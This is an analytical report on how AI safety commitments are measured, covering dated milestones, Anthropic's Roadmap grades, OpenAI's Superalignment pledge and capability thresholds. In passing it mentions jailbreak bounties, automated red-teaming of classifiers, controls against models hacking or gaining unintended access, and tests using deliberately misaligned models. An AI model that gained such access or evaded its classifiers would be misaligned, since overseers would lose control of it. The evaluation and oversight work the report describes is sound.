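# Measurable milestones and proxy metrics in AI safety commitments

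## What AI safety commitments promise and what can be counted

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to do, achieve or refrain from something for the sake of safety. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have made many such promises, some to governments and some in their own policies. Most are voluntary. The companies report their progress using things a reader can check or count, such as whether a document was published on time or a score on a test. It is much harder to determine whether the commitments have made the world safer.

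### From effort to lower risk

Suppose a developer promises to make its model "hard to misuse for weapons", and has biological weapons in mind. It spends resources (inputs), carries out work with them (activities) and produces results (outputs). If all goes well, the outputs then change something in the world (an outcome), and the risk falls.

The inputs are staff, money and computing power. The developer knows these almost exactly because payrolls and server logs record them. Outsiders know only what the developer discloses, but each input is still a definite amount that was clearly spent by that developer. Even a large budget may produce no results.

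The activities are mostly tests. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its entry for an international reporting scheme, describes checking the company's models for chemical, biological and cyber risks through internal testing, outside collaborations and red-teaming. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. For example, a biologist might pose as a student and try to coax the model into explaining how to culture a pathogen. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, OpenAI distinguished red-teaming by its own staff, by outsiders, and by other AI models that generate attacks automatically.

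It is easier to establish that a test took place than to judge how thorough it was. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with a model named Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A count of "external evaluations completed" would be the same whether the evaluator had four days or 20.

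The outputs come next. The developer might release a classifier, a program that reads requests and answers and blocks those that seem to be about, for example, making a pathogen. It will probably also publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A typical card might include the model's results on questions about dangerous viruses. Anyone can check whether a card exists, though NPR found that cards can give little detail about how the developer reached the results. Outsiders with access to the model can also test the classifier by sending requests and seeing what it blocks. Outputs are the last link in the chain that the developer can clearly take credit for, since it made them.

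The promise is meant to reduce successful misuse, which is hard to observe. The developer can count the requests that its classifier blocked, but that number could rise because the classifier improved, because more people attempted misuse, or because a cruder rule now also blocks biology students. The count leaves out successful misuses because they got past the safeguard. Some may come to light later through the police or the press, and others never will.

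The problem is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a classifier people would carry out one serious attack with the model's help every ten years on average, and that the classifier cuts this to one every twenty. If attacks occur independently, the chance of a year without any is about 90 per cent without the classifier and 95 per cent with it. A year without an attack is likely either way, so it is almost no evidence that the classifier works. A decade without one would be somewhat better evidence, since the chances are then about 37 and 61 per cent, but the developer would probably have replaced the model many times by then.

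Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that people might judge success in AI as they judge it for airlines, by punctuality and the absence of crashes. These outcome measures work for airlines because flights are numerous, crashes are hard to hide, and investigators can usually find the cause. None of these conditions clearly holds for the misuse of a model in weapons work, though cases of more common harms, such as fraud, might be numerous enough to meet the first.

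Even if there were a real fall in misuse, its cause would be unclear. The police might have broken up a group, or attackers might have moved to a rival's model or to one they could download and run without a classifier. If the attackers moved, the developer's own record would improve while the number of attacks worldwide stayed the same.

Risk, finally, is the likelihood of harms combined with their severity. A model that often produces insults may carry less risk than one that very occasionally helps somebody to spread a disease. Analysts cannot observe risk directly, so they have to estimate it. To credit a safety programme with lowering risk, they must also estimate what would have happened without the programme. The model also changes in the meantime, so risk can rise even as safeguards improve. Suppose a new classifier lets through 10 dangerous answers per hundred attempts instead of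 20, but a more capable model triples the share of those answers that are good enough to use. The number of usable answers per hundred attempts then rises by half.

### The forms that commitments take

The first major set of promises to a government came in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments. Companies were to:

- red-team their models, with both internal and external testers;
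- work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- help users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on risks to society;
- build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

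The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

Under the first of the eight White House voluntary commitments, companies give "significant attention" in their red-teaming to the ways in which a model can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development". A company keeps this commitment by testing for the risk, whatever it finds. The other commitments are much the same, covering inputs such as "invest in cybersecurity" or outputs such as "publish reports", and none of the eight specifies how much misuse should fall. The activities themselves are also loosely described. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company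 had done enough, and had to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score companies.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. The signatories were more international this time, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai alongside the large American firms. According to the UK government, each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models and when severe risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. This is closer to a promise about risk itself than anything in the 2023 text. However, the companies would set the thresholds themselves,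 with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments where appropriate.

Some developers had already written frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. OpenAI (2025), a progress account for the Paris summit, dates the company's own Preparedness Framework to December 2023 and describes it as "a living document". A single company makes the promise in a framework and can also revise it.

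The newest form of commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) President Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

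The accord fills one page. A summary by a law firm, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sets out the four layers of control that each company promises:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent models from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to technical systems.
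2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) notes that it contains no penalty for a breach. The signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also names no common auditor or single testing method; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that this lets them "define what counts as safety".

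The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the six companies and the White House announced one (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, the companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet to review compliance, which is softer wording than that of the other deadlines.

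### Four kinds of measure

Developers and their observers mostly track promises of this sort with four kinds of measure.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Whether a stated result has arrived, usually by a date | A signatory of the 2026 accord hires an external auditor by 31 December |
| Capability threshold | Whether a model has reached a level of dangerous ability that calls for stated safety measures | A model can give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, so the developer must add safeguards before release |
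| Output count | How much a programme has done or produced | The number of system cards a developer published in a year |
| Test score | How well a model did on a set of tasks | A model declines 480 of 500 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 96 per cent |

Many test scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers, such as 500 multiple-choice questions on laboratory virology with an answer key. Because the tasks stay the same, anyone with access can run two models on them and compare the results.

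In practice the kinds overlap. A safety update that OpenAI issued around the time of GPT-4o, its 2024 model, contains both a threshold and a count in one paragraph. Under the threshold, OpenAI would not release a model that crossed the "Medium" risk level of its framework until added safeguards brought the score back down to "Medium". The count is of the more than 70 external experts who helped assess GPT-4o. The threshold applies to release decisions, while the count gives the size of the assessment without showing what the experts found. The number of experts is strictly closer to an input, but developers tend to present such figures as work done. Thresholds also depend on test scores, since somebody has to judge from a model's results whether it has reached the specified level.

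Each of the four usually serves as a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters. The refusal rate, for example, often stands in for the number of people who would succeed in misusing the model. There are decent reasons to use proxies, since people can observe so little of the final outcomes. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the AI research nonprofit Transluce, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its systems. In the same article, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, cautioned that it is very difficult to ensure that such results provide much information beyond the settings of the test.

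A proxy can also become less informative over time. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target.

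## Dated milestones and how companies grade their own progress

"We will improve our red-teaming" is a poor milestone, because nobody could ever show that the developer had failed. To check a milestone, an outsider needs to know:

1. what must be true once the developer has reached it;
2. by what date;
3. who judges whether the developer has reached it;
4. who may change the wording or the date;
5. what follows if the developer misses it.

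The plan for each signatory of the 2026 White House accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December has a clear date, and most people would agree on whether a company had hired an auditor. But if the company could decide which firms count as external, rewrite the promise at will and miss the date without consequence, its promise would be closer to a forecast than to an obligation. A published forecast is still useful because the public can see whether it turned out to be wrong.

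### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and policy. Anthropic (2026) called the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and said it would openly grade its own progress. The same rewrite dropped a commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the Roadmap was partly meant to compensate for such changes. Anthropic logs each revision and archives the old wording, so the five questions can be applied to the Roadmap in some detail.

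Anthropic's goals vary in how clearly they describe success. One was to build a red-teaming method that finds at least as much as hundreds of outside participants, which someone could test by comparing the two. Another, "Leveling up across the board", is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, and people could disagree about how many that is. Anthropic also redacts parts of the public version, partly to avoid informing attackers. The dates are mostly clear and run from April 2026 to July 2027.

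Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the goals, which Williams and Freund describe as the company "grading its own homework". Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a third party reviews about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but the review excludes "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had published a Roadmap and reported on it without asking whether its security had improved. Full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors) see the unredacted goals and could object if Anthropic assessed itself too generously.

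Outsiders who have reviewed the substance did so under conditions Anthropic set. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, a regular publication on the dangers of its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but said that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic also grades itself more broadly in its Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026), a yearly assessment of the company's progress towards its charter.

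The board must approve any change to the policy itself, in consultation with the Trust, but Anthropic set no such procedure for the Roadmap, which is "subject to change". The company did promise to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because it could not achieve it. If Anthropic misses a goal, it must discuss the failure in its next Risk Report, and Williams and Freund note that it has said falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. The penalty for missing a goal is therefore embarrassment, which depends on somebody noticing.

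### What happened to the goals

By 19 October 2026, Anthropic had removed most of its original goals from the Roadmap as completed or retired. The table's last column classes each result as an output, an outcome or a new capability of the safety team, such as finding faults faster.

| Goal | Target date | Result, according to Anthropic | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects | Output |
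| Moonshot: Phase 1 of a mock high-security environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" | Output |
| Moonshot: prototype that traces answers to a model's weights | 30 September 2026 | Achieved | Capability of the safety team |
| Internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, no successor goal | Output |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met by 8 July | Output |
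| World-class internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 | Capability of the safety team |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October | Mostly output |

The "moonshots" are long-shot research projects on defence against the best-resourced attackers, such as states. The original goal was to select and begin one to three projects by 1 April and to set further goals for each, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*. Anthropic was "highly confident" that it could do this, which is understandable because one project would have been enough. Beginning a project is, strictly speaking, an activity rather than an output, but this goal led to two more demanding goals.

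One of the two projects was a small mock-up of Anthropic's research under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and physical controls. Phase 1 covered only an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, due on 15 May. Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. Because of a typo, the Roadmap page then listed the date as 15 September for almost three months before the company corrected it. The error did no harm, but anyone checking the goal during that period would have marked work finished on 20 September as late.

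In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to see how much the precautions slowed the work, and drawn up an inventory of controls. It had not focused on the physical security controls, "in favor of other work". That is arguably not a shortfall under the definition of Phase 1, which was an inventory and an analysis, but it is one under the description of the whole project, which included physical controls. The archive gives the status as "Completed", so a count of completed goals would not show this difference.

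The other project was "provable inference", a way of signing a model's answers so that Anthropic can show which set of weights produced them. If an intruder secretly altered the model, its answers would no longer match. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its real systems and now signs all its internal traffic. The signing has caught one harmless glitch, which is some evidence that it can detect a fault. The company also renamed the project "inference verification", because "provable" suggested a narrower approach than it thought necessary. The change may well be right as engineering, but it means that the company dropped the most demanding word in the goal when it graded the work.

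Anthropic's data-retention goal shows how a company can meet its deadlines while producing little that outsiders can see. Some customers have a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations, making misuse harder to spot. In February the company promised to finish an internal analysis by 1 April and "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it". The details under the goal were weaker, since they let Anthropic announce instead that it would set no new goal. It finished the analysis on 29 March and made that announcement on 5 May, within the six weeks it had allowed itself. Anthropic says it is now working on a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, and that other internal processes will keep that work moving. Outsiders can confirm that it met both deadlines, but they cannot read the analysis or see the processes.

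The policy goal was to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", meaning legal requirements that become stricter as models become more dangerous. On 8 July Anthropic announced that it considered its Advanced AI Framework to meet the goal. Anyone can read and judge the proposals. Governments decide whether to adopt them, so it would be unfair to grade the company on adoption alone, but the proposals do not lower anyone's risk until a government adopts them.

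#### The red-teaming result

Red-teaming is the goal with the best evidence. Anthropic runs bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around safeguards such as its classifiers for biological weapons. The February goal was an internal red-teaming method that could match or exceed the "collective abilities" of all the bounty participants. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success because this was a research problem.

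Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The comparison covered 24 pairs, each combining one of eight bounty questions with one of three generations of classifier. According to Anthropic, the system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

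The 24 results are not fully independent, since an attack that works on one generation of classifier may well work on the next, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. Only one result was a draw, so the system must have beaten the best human on all three classifiers for seven of the eight questions. If we treat each question as a single contest between equals, the chance of winning all seven is 1 in 128. The test was also fairly hard, because the best human submission could come from a different person for each pair of question and classifier.

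The result still calls for caution because the original goal covered chemical as well as biological weapons, and Anthropic reported a comparison on biological classifiers only. Anthropic also wanted to know whose findings were "more substantial in aggregate". That could include how many different jailbreaks each side found, which can't be determined from the best submission for each pair. In its October update, the company promised a fuller account later, so outsiders could not yet examine the attacks or the scoring.

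If the result is entirely sound, it is a real gain for the safety team, because engineers can find holes in days and repair them sooner. But the risk doesn't fall until they make the repairs. The result also doesn't cover systems on which the classifier is not running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, described one such case, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Even excellent red-teaming of the classifiers that were switched on would not have closed this gap.

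#### The alignment goal

Claude's Constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. "Upholding" it involved several tasks due by 1 October 2026. Anthropic was to keep the public text up to date, review a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the text, and assess how its models behave. The assessments were to draw on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The company also planned to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models were aligned, probably by trying its tests on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

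Reporting on this goal in October, Anthropic said it had kept the Constitution current and included evidence from interpretability in all its recent system cards. It had also red-teamed its alignment arguments, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had stopped running the training-data review routinely because the review had found nothing that existing checks missed. Anthropic then retired the goal, saying it wanted to spend more time considering which goals are most effective for alignment.

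"Retired" is an awkward grade, and Anthropic gave it 18 days after the target date. Several parts of the work would probably have earned a pass, but the red-teaming would have failed. Anthropic did not set a new dated goal to replace this one, so one of the Roadmap's four areas no longer has any. That area still has a minimum promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Before July, the 90 days ran from the relevant internal update to the text, which could be earlier than the deployment. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it can give the company more time.

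None of the finished goals was an outcome. Anthropic's alignment goal comes closest, with an undated long-term aim that released models should rarely commit egregious violations of the Constitution in real use unless someone has jailbroken them. The company could estimate how often this happens by sampling real conversations, then publish the rate. The rate would be imperfect because Anthropic limited the aim to violations that Claude itself could detect, but it would measure how models treat people in practice, and readers could track it from year to year.

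#### Goals that are still open

As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic had added nothing to its log since 19 October. Five dated goals were open:

- a policy proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, outsiders with unusually deep access to a company, by 15 December 2026;
- automated investigation of misuse, with little or no human involvement, by 1 January 2027;
- central records of all critical AI development within the company, with AI searching them for threats, by 1 January 2027;
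- a policy framework on the pace of AI development, by 15 January 2027;
- "Leveling up across the board", by 1 July 2027.

In October the company made the last of these more demanding by adding goals for the physical security of its data centres and the security of its computing platform. The goal on pace, by contrast, is almost impossible to miss, because Anthropic would fail only if it published neither a proposal nor an explanation of why it decided against one.

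Anthropic's chief executive has already written about the subjects of both policy goals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation that include embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. He called it "an early outline" and reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The essay could easily become the basis of the two proposals, but it would be reasonable to ask for more than an outline before marking the goals as met.

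### When a review finds nothing

If Anthropic's review of training data finds no faults, the data may be clean, or the review may be bad at finding them. Many safety checks have the same problem.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that before a review there is a 50 per cent chance that the data contains a serious fault, and that the review, which never raises a false alarm, reports finding nothing. If the review would catch such a fault nine times out of ten, that report lowers the chance of a fault to about 9 per cent. If it would catch the fault only one time in ten, the same report lowers the chance only to about 47 per cent.

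Reviewers can find out which case applies by planting known faults in a sample, such as examples that reward a model for lying, and counting how many the review catches. Anthropic proposed a similar test of its alignment assessments, using deliberately misaligned models. Its October update gives no detection rate for the data review. The original plan also limited the review to conflicts "that Claude itself can detect", which would leave out faults that Claude cannot recognise, perhaps because earlier training had given it the same faults.

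Anthropic claimed only that the new review caught nothing its other checks were missing, not that the data was clean. If so, stopping the routine may be sensible, and a later run on another sample, which again flagged nothing, supports this a little more. But two checks that agree can both miss the same faults, especially if they rely on similar models. I read the episode as weak evidence about the data and somewhat better evidence that this particular review was not worth the effort. Anthropic and its readers would have learned a good deal more if the company had planted faults before retiring the review.

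### When a company moves a date

Anthropic said it moved Phase 1 from May to September because it wanted the same people to work on "Leveling up across the board", which it expected to bring larger safety benefits. Early discussions had also left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. If both judgements were right, keeping to the May date would have made the company's systems less secure, even though it would have avoided what looks like a missed deadline.

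The May date was a wrong forecast, but the delay may have been a good decision. To tell a good reason from an excuse, an outsider can look at when the company announced the change and what it offered in exchange. The timing counts in Anthropic's favour, because it announced the change before the deadline and gave its reasons. The exchange is harder to assess. Anthropic expected "significant progress" on the security improvements within months, but it left their target date at 1 July 2027 and set no earlier date for any part of them. An interim date for some of the improvements would have helped outsiders check what the security work had gained from the four and a half months that Phase 1 lost.

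The original Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It said the extra days had improved "elicitation", the work of drawing out everything a model can do, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. Doubling the interval is a large response to a trivial delay, and it leaves more time in which a model can improve between tests, although rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities. The change also shows that a count of missed deadlines is a poor measure of safety, because the same team working at the same speed would have missed none under the new interval.

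### Whether goals that a company can rewrite bind it

Anthropic defends the Roadmap by arguing that public goals act as a "forcing function" that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. Improving security can require many departments to cooperate and can conflict with commercial priorities. A manager can point to a published date when another team wants the same engineers. On this view, the goals do not need to be binding because their main effect is inside the company.

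There is some evidence for this. Anthropic credits earlier versions of its policy with pushing it to develop classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, part of the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025. However, the company had intended those versions to make such safeguards a requirement for launching more capable models, so a team that failed to finish them could have delayed a launch. Nothing in the Roadmap delays a launch, so the earlier success is weaker evidence for the Roadmap than Anthropic suggests. It mainly supports the claim that safety goals work when something the company wants depends on them.

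The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that goals which are explicitly not commitments leave Anthropic with almost no meaningful restrictions on its decisions to release models. In a companion post with the same main title, thezvi argued that the company had already broken promises people had relied on, making its next ones harder to trust. This is a reasonable worry about any goal that a company sets and can edit itself. If a company drops a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, outsiders learn that the remaining commitments may simply be the easy ones.

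Williams and Freund share some of the worry but take a more favourable view. They think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it will not follow, and they see value in near-term goals that outsiders can compare with results. They also suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for the goals in its Roadmap, a firmer commitment that would have been a relatively small burden. These are only inputs, but a company cannot meet a staffing minimum by redescribing what it has done.

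In *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026), thezvi wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the Risk Reports, because they had revealed a lot of information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. The October log also disclosed that red-teaming was less extensive than planned, which a company interested only in appearances would probably not have volunteered. The openness therefore seems real, and it makes it harder for Anthropic to back away from a goal quietly, though it can't prevent the company from doing so openly, as happened with the alignment goal.

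A more recent decision has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop stronger protections against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. A miss would have a serious consequence, since each week without the new model presumably costs Anthropic revenue, but nobody outside the company can check whether it is "satisfied". A milestone that combined a published test with a release that waits for it would be much stronger than either alone.

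### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made a larger promise in July 2023, when it created a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and to do so within four years, by July 2027. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured.

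The pledge combined an input with something close to an outcome, and both were difficult to check. Only people inside OpenAI could count the computing power, and OpenAI did not specify how it would spread it over the four years. The share was also of a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total computing power later grew fourfold, the pledge would fall from 20 to 5 per cent of the total. OpenAI conceded that it might not solve alignment within four years, and researchers have no agreed test for whether somebody has solved it.

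Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team before it was a year old, saying it would integrate the work into its wider research. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had come second to products. In the same month, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised 20 per cent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. If OpenAI had published a yearly figure for the team's computing power, outsiders could have spotted the problem without waiting for resignations and leaks. Anthropic's log is softly worded, but it is better in this respect because readers can follow what happened to each goal.

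Google, Meta and xAI have also had dated safety goals, including deadlines for documents. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind, which published its own in May 2024, aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. xAI published a draft for the Paris summit and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. Outsiders can easily check such deadlines, and they noticed xAI's delay at once. But meeting a deadline does not show whether the document changes how a company trains or releases its models.

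### Dated goals for capability

OpenAI has also set dates for what its models should be able to do. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities.

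OpenAI graded this goal by its own measurements, as Anthropic does with its Roadmap, and the grade again depends on the definition. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a human to intervene. That is compatible with "intern", since interns need help, but it fits poorly with a strict reading of "automated".

The larger difference from a safety goal is the incentives. A company that wants faster research has a strong commercial reason to build an automated researcher, and it will probably notice if the system does not work, because the research will not get done. It therefore needs no outside pressure to pursue the goal. Safety goals offer a weaker commercial reward, and failures can stay hidden for years, so progress on them depends more on published dates and careful grading.

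It would therefore help if companies set each safety goal's due date before the date when they expect the capability that makes it necessary. Anthropic does this to some extent. It considers it plausible that AI systems could fully automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have achieved most of its Roadmap by then. But its broadest security goal, "Leveling up across the board", is not due until July 2027. Anthropic also still lists consistent measures for upholding Claude's Constitution among the things it expects to have in place by early 2027, although it retired the dated goal for that work in October.

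## Capability thresholds that trigger safety measures

A capability threshold marks a level of danger at which a company has to act, unlike a milestone, which the company tries to reach. It usually has no date, because nobody knows in advance when a model will reach it. A developer whose models stay below the threshold can keep the commitment for years without doing anything. Crossing the threshold is a failure only if the developer does not notice or does not act.

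### From a feared harm to a safeguard

To set a threshold for biological weapons, a developer might:

1. name a harm, such as an attack with a pathogen that kills thousands of people;
2. state the ability that would make such an attack more likely, such as guiding a biology student through the work;
3. choose tests that stand for this ability, such as questions on laboratory virology;
4. set a cut-off, such as the average score of trained virologists;
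5. attach safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous answers.

Every step relies on a proxy. The list of harms stands in for everything severe that a model might do, so a danger missing from the list triggers no safety measures. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations, which had only been under "active assessment". Anthropic therefore has no threshold for helping people hack, the area in which OpenAI declared its first "Critical" model six months later.

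The ability named in a capability threshold is a proxy for attacks. It is a good proxy only if a lack of expertise is what prevents attacks, rather than a lack of money or of people who want to kill thousands. The tests for that ability use written answers as a substitute for months of laboratory work. The cut-off turns a gradual change into a yes or a no, although a model just below it is hardly safer than one just above. The developer can also confirm that it has switched on a classifier much more easily than it can confirm that the classifier stops capable attackers.

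### How developers word their thresholds

In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic sets thresholds for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for novel ones, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. OpenAI sets two capability levels for each danger it tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "High" as an ability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" as one that could open unprecedented new pathways. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

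| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Numbers | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None | What counts as significant help |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Rough examples, such as "hundreds" of specialists and a budget of millions of dollars | Whether the model really replaces a specialist |
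| Anthropic, automated AI research | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Cost within a factor of five; twice the pace | The normal pace, and the cause of any speed-up |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out novel attacks given only a broad goal | None | How many systems are "many" |

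None of these definitions includes a test or a passing score. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to act on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the company's case relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the decisions.

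Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. It supplements early-warning tests with a broader analysis of the model's abilities and "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). A test score can therefore warn of a risk, but the company still has to judge whether that risk is acceptable. It also applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains.

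Small changes in wording can make a threshold easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May 2026 it has covered damage comparable to that of COVID-19, which a model could reach sooner. But the model must now also stand in for a scarce specialist, which is harder than helping significantly. Anthropic said the revision better tracks the threat it is worried about. The text alone doesn't show whether a given model would cross the new threshold earlier or later than the old one.

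### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Testers can usually show more easily that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one. Making a pathogen takes many steps. If a model can't help with an essential step, even when experts try hard to get good answers from it, it probably can't guide a novice through the whole process. But a model that does well on every written test might still be a poor guide in a laboratory, where much depends on practical skill.

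Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would do well on the tests 95 per cent of the time, and a harmless one 40 per cent of the time. If the model does badly, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2 per cent, but if it does well, the chance rises only to about 37 per cent.

Suppose that models improve at written questions in general, so that 90 per cent of harmless ones also do well. A good result then leaves the chance that the model is dangerous at about 21 per cent, close to what it was before the test. The developer now learns little from the tests and still does not know whether the model is dangerous.

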